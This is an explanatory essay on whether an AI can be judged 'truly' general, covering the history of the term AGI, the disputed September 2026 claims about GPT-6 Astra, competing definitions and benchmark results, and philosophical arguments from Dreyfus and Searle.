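# Can it ever be settled whether an AI is "truly" general?

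## What general intelligence means and who says it has arrived

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to handle many different kinds of problems, including ones a system's makers never prepared it for. An AI system with this ability is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and several AI companies have made building it their stated goal. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived. Other people, looking at the same model and much the same test results, said that it had not, or that nobody could tell. They disagreed partly about what the model could do and partly about what general intelligence requires, which researchers have disputed for as long as they have used the term.

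### Breadth and level

The usual opposite of "general" is "narrow". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow because it could only play chess. A pocket calculator is also narrow, though it is far better at arithmetic than any human. The first chatbots to run on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) got a lot wrong, but they could attempt a poem, a recipe or an explanation of inflation. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses calculators and early language models to show that breadth, meaning how many kinds of task a system can do, varies independently of level, meaning how well it does them.

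In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind built a grading scheme on this distinction. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", with narrow and general systems graded separately. The researchers rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", meaning about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They did not specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must manage to count as general.

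Someone who cares only about breadth can therefore hold that AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued this in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. In Musser's account, he reasons that predicting the next word is an unusual single task because doing it well requires learning grammar and a great deal about the world, and once a system has language, users can ask it to do an endless variety of things. He complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superhuman intelligence, or when they are wondering whether the machine is conscious. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

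A few terms help in comparing such views. A *requirement* is something a definition says a system must have or do to count as generally intelligent. A *threshold* is how much of it is enough. Since nobody can test a system on everything, any judgement of breadth relies on a *task set*, the tasks that count, and a *weighting*, how much each one counts. If a system drafts contracts better than most lawyers but cannot fold a shirt, whether it is general depends a good deal on how much weight folding shirts is given.

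### Where the term came from

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article whose title asks why people still refuse to call so strong a model AGI, says that the phrase "artificial general intelligence" was coined twice, independently. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, in a paper on automated arms production and the risks of new technology, but hardly anyone noticed. In 2001 a group of researchers began planning a book about machines with the full range of human intelligence. By then "artificial intelligence" covered chess programs and spam filters, so they wanted another name. They rejected something like "real artificial intelligence", and nobody liked "synthetic intelligence". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested putting "general" in the middle, and the group settled on that in 2002. Around 2005 Gubrud said in an online discussion that he had used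 the phrase first, and the group confirmed that he had.

The term "artificial general intelligence" was from the start a criticism of other AI research. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it caught on among people who thought projects like Deep Blue had drawn the field away from its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, took it as an insult to everyone else in the field, and she points out that some of the "narrow" work on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

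Since then the meaning has moved in two directions. Early ideas of a generally intelligent machine included physical tasks. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon grease a car as well as read Shakespeare, and a later test asked a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, when robots lagged behind, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" ones among them. Each step removed tasks and made the label easier to earn without any machine improving. Meanwhile, the drift that Agüera y Arcas complains of raised the required level from roughly human to superhuman. People who learned the term in 2005 may well mean something different by it than people who learned it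 in 2025.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model can work directly inside ordinary software, filling in forms or laying out a circuit board, whereas earlier models mostly advised people on what to do. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and that he ended the briefing with the words quoted in its title.

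Greg Brockman hedged his claim that AGI has arrived a good deal. He said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (briefing account reproduced in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The body of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses "AGI" only in the name of a benchmark.

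Brockman gave a fuller explanation in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". People define AGI differently, he said, and the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself, or the one after. He was predicting which model other people would count as AGI, a more modest claim than the headlines suggest.

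Jensen Huang of Nvidia was blunter, writing on social media that "AGI has arrived." *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported the post two days later. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* dates it to 6 September and notes that Huang had made the same announcement in March because of AI agents such as OpenClaw. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, so Huang had a commercial reason to be enthusiastic. His word therefore deserves less weight, though he could still be right. According to TechSpot, he had also said on an earnings call in August that AGI was already here for certain tasks. If generality means breadth, "general for certain tasks" is close to a contradiction, and Huang seems to have been talking about level of performance.

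### The people who disagreed

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra could do everything a human mind can. He told Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he fully expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to how current machines get their abilities. He said a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person despite having read far less.

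The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark on which Astra had just scored almost perfectly, also declined to call the model AGI when it praised the result in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It had warned in advance that a top score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

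Others doubted that anyone could tell whether AGI had arrived. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans OpenAI meant by "generally smarter than humans", and smarter at what. She does not think Astra has achieved AGI, because in her view no definition is stable enough to judge it by. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". A month after the launch, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that scientists were still unsure anyone could tell whether AGI had been achieved.

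Huxiu argues for the sceptics that if a machine had reached general intelligence, the dispute would have died down, so the dispute itself shows that none has. This works only if everyone uses the same threshold. If people use different thresholds, a machine can pass one person's and fall short of another's, and the dispute will continue at least until it has passed them all.

By mid-November, the case no longer depended on a single model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores above 97 percent on the benchmark that had caused the excitement in September.

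### Three questions under one word

These people are often answering different questions. Walsh's bet is about what a system can do. Somebody could settle it by finding the task, giving it to an eight-year-old and to Astra, and comparing the results. Such tests can be hard to design, and researchers argue about whether a score reflects ability or a generous set-up, but they know what kind of evidence would help.

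Most of Johnson's complaints are about a separate question, what the word "general" requires. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that runs autonomously and does better than people at most economically valuable work. Johnson asks why economic value should set the threshold, and why the definition leaves out care, responsibility and ethical judgement. More test results for Astra would not settle this, because they can't determine how much care ought to count. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that outperformed people at most paid work but needed a thousand times as much practice to learn anything new would meet the charter's definition and fail ARC Prize's, even if the two sides agreed on every fact about how it behaves.

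*Realism* about general intelligence is the view that a system has it or lacks it, whatever anyone's standards are. On this view, general intelligence is like malaria in one respect. Doctors argued for centuries over which fevers belonged together, but whatever criteria they preferred, some of their patients had a particular parasite in the blood and others did not. Being tall, by contrast, depends on the comparison group. A man of 180 centimetres is tall among jockeys and short among basketball players, and once we know his height and the group, there is nothing left to discover about whether he is tall.

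The realist can cite evidence from psychology. People who do well on one set of mental tests tend to do well on others, and many researchers attribute this to a single underlying factor called *g*. Others reject that explanation. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that mental abilities can interfere with each other, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but, for related reasons, plan badly.

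Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Walsh could win his bet without Agüera y Arcas having to change his verdict, since a few childish failures barely reduce breadth as Agüera y Arcas measures it. Brockman leaves the decision to the reader, as if generality were a matter of degree, like height. Johnson says that a high score cannot show that a system has entered "a fundamentally different category of intelligence", which leaves open the possibility that such a category exists.

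### What "truly" adds

If someone agrees that Astra is general and then asks whether it is *truly* general, listeners learn nothing more from the second question about what Astra will do. People add "truly" for other purposes, which differ from speaker to speaker.

"Truly" often adds a requirement that looser talk leaves out. Bach's "truly intelligent" system has to learn from little data, so a machine that reaches the same answers after reading the whole internet doesn't qualify. The book planners of 2001 similarly considered calling their subject "real" AI, by which they meant the ambitious kind rather than spam filters. Used this way, "truly" concerns what "general" or "intelligent" requires, and we can ask the speaker to state the requirement.

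"Truly" can also work as it does in "truly gold". Pyrite looks like gold, but its chemistry makes it a fake, whatever buyers think. Someone who says that Astra behaves as a general intelligence would but still isn't truly one may mean that Astra lacks something beneath the behaviour. This claim assumes realism, and anyone who makes it also needs to explain what is missing. Some people have consciousness in mind, which Agüera y Arcas would count as a change of subject.

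One way to find out which meaning a speaker intends is to ask what Astra would have to do, or be, to count as general. Engineers can work on any missing abilities the speaker lists. But if the speaker says no ability would be enough, more test results won't settle the question, and the speaker needs to explain what general intelligence is if a system can't show it by what it does.

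## What different definitions require, tested on one system

Most definitions of AGI set requirements for one of four things: performance across many tasks, paid work, a profile of human mental abilities, or efficiency in learning. Some people also insist that a general intelligence must act on its own, have a body, or understand what it does. GPT-6 Astra is a good system to test these definitions on because it was the subject of the September announcements and people outside OpenAI have tested it.

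### Performance across tasks

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's six levels, with fairly exact thresholds. It compares a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so the system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate speakers. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and the next level requires the 99th. A "competent AGI" has to reach the median on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues think this level is closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. Their September 2025 revision still listed it as "not yet achieved".

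They leave open which tasks to test, what share of them a system has to pass, and whether some should be compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since individual people have gaps too and are still generally intelligent. But they also write that a critic can show a system is not an AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a system that could do 95 percent of the tasks would qualify under the first and be ruled out by the second.

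Early in 2026, the writer Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that the best models were not AGI because they still did some things worse than almost anyone, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Such evidence can go out of date quickly. Todd also cited the models' failure to finish children's Pokémon games, but an OpenAI model had finished one by July.

The scheme also has only two grades of breadth, "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are. Anyone who adopts their scale can say how general Astra is, but must also choose a cutoff to say whether it is general.

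### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. "Most" could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of the wages paid, and a system might meet one of these standards but not another. The charter also doesn't specify whether manual work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. They also point out that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market price.

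The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct evidence on this definition. It consists of 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the original brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

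In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 20.8 percent for Astra and 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 itself. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and chose which results to print, but its own older models score at most slightly higher than Astra, so the table doesn't appear biased on this point.

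Astra therefore fails about four projects in five, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most paid work. The index is also more lenient than the charter in that it counts a draw with the professional as a success and leaves out physical labour and projects that involve dealing with a client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could take over whole jobs. A low score on the index is thus stronger evidence that a system doesn't meet the charter's definition than a high score would be that it does.

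### A profile of human abilities

A third definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), requires a system to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing how people's results on different mental tests correlate. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

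The list omits specialised job skills and physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities, including touch and smell, that appear in the underlying psychology but not in the list. Hendrycks and colleagues left them out because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

Others have criticised the equal weighting. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions could be generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. This is a good objection to reading 90 points as "nearly AGI", but it doesn't change the verdict. Under a definition that requires all 100 points, a system can't make up for a zero in memory, whatever the weights.

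The threshold is a bigger problem. A deaf historian would lose most of the ten points for hearing, and a few more for remembering sounds, yet nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Conversely, Todd worries that a system could reach 100 and still lack abilities that are hard to test. No score for Astra on this scale is known.

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team proposed a different profile in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It covers ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The team would plot a system's performance against people's on each faculty, without adding up a total. They write that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. They illustrate the method with invented systems, so the paper doesn't show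 whether Astra meets this standard either.

Burnell and colleagues also changed the comparison group from people with the relevant skill, which the earlier DeepMind scheme used, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that translates clumsily from Finnish into Portuguese would beat nearly everyone in the new group but lose to nearly everyone in the old one. Todd prefers the skilled group because employers don't hire people at random.

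### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, thinks skill alone is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce high skill at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure has to account for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differ from those it has met. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

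This definition has no threshold for AGI, but ARC Prize's version uses human learners as the standard. It doesn't count how much a system can already do, so an elderly judge who struggles to learn new software but reasons superbly about contracts would do badly on it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word.

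The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 applies the idea through small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize first tested the games on about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions on each level as the human baseline. Astra's best score was 99.9 percent. In a run at maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

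Still, the games test only part of what the definition requires. Toby Walsh told Information Age that they measure "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and not the rest of human intelligence. They have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks. The action count also leaves out the vast amount of material Astra learned from before its first move, which Chollet's definition requires us to take into account. ARC Prize tries to do so by building games that need only very basic knowledge, but someone like Joscha Bach, who wants a machine to get by on less reading than a person, can reasonably reply that Astra did its practice before the test began.

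### Autonomy, a body and understanding

OpenAI's charter includes autonomy, as does the 2007 book that gave the field its name, which called for "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from a person doing everything to an AI acting entirely by itself. They reason that a company could build a very capable system and let it act only on request. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for auditing definitions of AGI, credits them for being explicit about this. Nobody has said how much independence makes a system "highly autonomous". The freelance projects give some indication of how independently Astra can work, since agents have to finish them without help.

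The requirement for a body goes back to early ideas of AGI, and the coffee test is its best-known form. Morris and colleagues hold that physical skills make a system more general but are not necessary. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives them far more importance, with the formula

G = 0.5 × C + 0.5 × S

where G is generality, C is the average score on cognitive abilities such as verbal and quantitative reasoning, S is the score for sensing and moving, and each score runs from 0 to 1. A brilliant reasoner with no body gets 0.5. So does a machine that moves perfectly and can't reason at all, which suggests that half is too much. For Astra, Anthropic reports 29.8 percent on a robotics simulation that it ran itself, against 64.9 percent for Fable 5.2. That is some evidence about controlling a robot, but it is a long way from making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

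People who require understanding often have in mind the philosopher John Searle's idea of "strong AI", a program that really has a mind and doesn't just behave as if it had one. Morris and colleagues set this requirement aside because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness or similar qualities in a machine. That is a good reason for engineers to measure something else, but it doesn't show that understanding is irrelevant to general intelligence.

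### The verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra with many tests proposed since 1950, including the coffee test, psychometric tests and ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. The society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities.

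The table below applies the main definitions to Astra, along with the extra requirements and the oldest of the tests.

| Definition or requirement | Threshold | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Emerging AGI", Morris and colleagues | Unskilled person's level or somewhat better, across a wide range of tasks | The much weaker ChatGPT of 2023 had this rating | Met |
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No agreed task set; fails most freelance projects | Undecided, leaning towards no |
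| Economic work, OpenAI's charter | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index | Not met |
| Ten abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points out of 100 | No known result | Unknown |
| Ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues | No lag behind people on any faculty | No known result | Unknown |
| Efficient learning, ARC Prize, standard setup | Any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | Not met |
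| Efficient learning, ARC Prize, OpenAI's adapter | The same | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Passes the benchmark; wider definition undecided |
| Autonomy | None stated | No direct result | Unknown |
| A body | Coffee in a stranger's kitchen, in the best-known version | No result; 29.8% on a robotics simulation | Not shown |
| Understanding | None agreed | No accepted test | Unknown |
| Imitation game | Passing for a human in conversation | Earlier GPT models only | No result for Astra itself |

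Astra clearly meets only the most lenient definition, which chatbots had already met in 2023, and clearly misses the one in OpenAI's charter. Most of the other rows lack a test result, an agreed threshold, or both, so Brockman and his critics could disagree without either side getting a fact wrong.

### Which system to judge

ARC-AGI-3 takes up two rows because Astra got two very different scores on it. To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7 percent. OpenAI's adapter also kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew long. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9 percent, and the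 run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

Memory affected the score more than reasoning effort did. The Next Web pointed out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. The outlet also noted that many reports, including its own, had compared the 99.9 percent with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness.

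OpenAI had made its case for the adapter before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, and its oldest moves once the record grew too long, so Sol had to work out the game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

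ARC Prize replies that the two setups measure different things. The standard setup compares models on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under it. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it.

The adapter seems the fairer test of whether the system people use is general, since the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move. Even Astra's lower score, 62.7 percent, may not be below the human level, because OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. The comparison is rough because Astra's score comes from a different set of games. Still, the "not met" in the table depends on ARC Prize's requirement that an AGI solve the games, and someone who required only an average human score might well write "met".

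In a third setup, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote maze solvers and other small tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help. Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the whole system, tools included, and giving people the same tools. They admit that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on what someone has built around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

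Around the time of the announcements, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model produced the proof, while Astra formalised and checked it. The proof is therefore evidence about OpenAI's systems as a group, but Astra shouldn't be credited with finding it.

### General compared with what?

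All four families measure AI against people. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks this is a mistake because people aren't general either. On a podcast in December 2025, when he was leaving Meta, he called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He said our sense of being general is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because we can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

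Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because brains are approximately Turing machines (idealised computers that can carry out any step-by-step procedure). He also found it remarkable that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

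*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026) sets out the case for LeCun's side at length. It argues that human intelligence is specialised, that AI can be very useful without being general, that nobody agrees on what AGI means, and that all the existing definitions are defective. It calls for researchers to pursue a different goal.

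Their first premise, that people aren't general, rests partly on chess. They write that Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards. This is true, but it concerns how well people play rather than breadth, which is how many things they can do at all. Echolocation is a better example, since bats navigate by it and most people can't, although some blind people learn a modest version.

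Hassabis's Turing-machine argument doesn't show that humans are general either. Like a brain, a home computer from 1982 is approximately a Turing machine, and with unlimited time and memory it could run any program ever written, but nobody thinks that makes it generally intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues rightly reply that what matters is what a brain can learn with the time, memory and attention it has.

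But then they overreach by comparing the tasks people can handle with the space of all possible functions, and find that we cover an infinitesimal part of it. Every other finite thing does too, so by this standard a person, a bat and a thermostat all score roughly zero, and the word "general" no longer distinguishes them. In ordinary use, something can be general without covering everything. A general hospital doesn't treat horses, but it is still more general than an eye clinic. Hassabis's examples of science and aircraft are much better evidence for generality in this everyday sense, because evolution did not prepare us for either.

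The second and third premises are easier to accept. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very useful even though it does nothing else, and the table above shows that people disagree about what AGI means. Neither premise establishes whether Astra is general.

The fourth premise is that every existing definition is impossible to satisfy, inconsistent, or impossible to assess. Goldfeder and colleagues base the charge of impossibility on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For each problem where a pattern continues, there is another where it breaks, so a method that relies on patterns loses on one what it gains on the other. This rules out a machine that beats all others at everything. But real problems are not an even sample of all possible ones, and real-world patterns often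 do continue. The theorem therefore doesn't stop one system from being good at every task that people care about. It is a weak objection to a definition like "competent AGI", which requires only the median skilled adult's level on most cognitive tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that definitions using human abilities as the standard are inconsistent and can't claim to be general. Chollet had already granted that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. It is a contradiction only if "general" has to mean "universal", which Hassabis denies. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that this is semantics, and answer that the wording of a goal matters because a field may otherwise devote its efforts to copying people. That is a reasonable worry about research strategy, but it doesn't make the definitions inconsistent.

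### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system qualifies if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't. They would measure this by how fast a system learns new skills. They acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's, but it drops the word "general" and doesn't use human performance as the benchmark.

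They also argue that specialists will win, so one AI should fold our proteins and another should fold our laundry. Their premise is that, with limited resources, a system that has to do both will do each worse than a specialist would. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent at designing proteins that bind to a target, with its safeguards off, and 39.4 percent on the robotics simulation. One model can evidently do some of both. But this is only a partial test of the premise, because Anthropic's table includes no specialist systems that might have done better. The premise is also hard to refute, because Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for general systems that develop specialised parts inside them. If a general system matched the best specialist, they could say it did so by specialising internally.

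Their doubts about today's language models have held up less well. These models produce text one piece at a time, and the paper argues that their errors grow exponentially with length. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that n steps all go right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, a model would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes errors are independent and the model never notices and fixes one. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as working for days on engineering problems and testing its own work as it goes.

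The new definition settles little more about Astra than the old ones did. Astra's fast learning in ARC Prize's games counts in its favour, but "any task humans can do" includes folding laundry, for which there is no result. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave others to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful, though they mention economic value and agreement across society as possible standards. Anyone who picks economic value will have to answer Rebecca Johnson's question about OpenAI's charter: why should care and ethical judgement count only when somebody pays for them?

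## The claim that AI will never be truly general

Some people hold that AI will never be truly general, whatever the next model's test results are. They may mean either of two things, and the arguments for the two have little in common.

*In-principle scepticism* is the claim that some barrier prevents any machine of a given kind from ever being generally intelligent. Anyone who defends it needs two premises:

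1. A general intelligence must have a certain feature, such as understanding, or the ability to cope with whatever turns up.
2. No machine of the given kind, for instance a digital computer or a program that learns from data, can have that feature.

*Shortfall scepticism* is the claim that AI will always fail to match humans in at least one respect. It could be true even if no particular gap is impossible to close, since engineers might close every gap they know of and find another each time. But it is only a prediction about performance. To conclude that AI will never be truly general, a sceptic must also assume that a system isn't truly general until it matches people in every respect.

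In-principle sceptics also disagree about what machines will lack. Some think people do things that machines never will, and building a machine that does those things would prove them wrong. Others would deny that a machine's performance amounted to intelligence even if it could do everything a person can, so building such a machine would not refute them.

### Skill that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, made the best-known early case for a limit on what machines can do in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Most AI researchers at the time wrote programs that applied explicit rules to explicit facts. Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't work like this. An instructor may tell a learner to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver changes by feel, taking in the hill, the engine and the traffic, and can't state a rule for when to do it.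 If we try to write one down, we soon need exceptions, and then further rules about when the exceptions apply. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they have bodies and grow up in a society, which gives them a sense of what matters.

Dreyfus argued that computers can't have everyday skill because they only follow rules, and everyday skill can't be put into rules. This argument uses "rules" in two senses. A neural network does follow rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. Nobody at OpenAI wrote down how to lay out a circuit board. The network learned the skill from examples, much as the driver learned to drive, and neither could put the skill into words. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he was attacking, but machine learning avoided the obstacle he had identified.

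Dreyfus anticipated this reply in the 1992 edition. He objected that a network would generalise in the wrong ways unless it shared our bodies and needs, because any set of examples fits many patterns and only a creature like us would pick the ones we care about. This is still a claim about ability, so a bodiless system that reliably identified what mattered in unfamiliar situations would refute it. Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions, is some evidence against Dreyfus, though a small game contains far fewer irrelevant details than a kitchen.

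### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching one batch with another. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. With good enough rules, his answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer running a program wouldn't understand either, since it does only what he is doing.

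SIUE's *Searle*, an outline from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, gives the formal version of the argument:

1. Programs are purely formal: they manipulate symbols by their shape (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents: their thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

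The best-known objection is the systems reply. On this view, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of the set-up, like the processor in a computer. Whatever understands Chinese would be the whole system of man, rules and records. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the entire system, and still not understand Chinese. A defender of the reply can say that the man might be running a process that understands Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a computer can simulate a different computer without taking on its abilities.

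The dispute is over the third premise. Its supporters note that we can interpret the same symbols in endlessly many ways, so the symbols alone don't determine what they are about. That is true of marks on paper, but it is less clear of a running program whose symbols are connected, through cameras or millions of conversations, to the things they stand for. The thought experiment makes the premise feel obvious because we focus on the man, the one part that both sides agree doesn't understand.

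Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't limit what a machine can do. His thought experiment assumes that the room answers every question as well as a native speaker. He had no objection to what he called weak AI, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that computers only simulate thought but are useful for studying it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant to show that digital computers can't understand language or think. Someone who accepts his argument could therefore watch a machine do every job on Earth and still say that it wasn't truly intelligent. No behaviour would refute this. Only a good theory of how brains come to have thoughts about things could, if it showed that running the right program was enough to have them.

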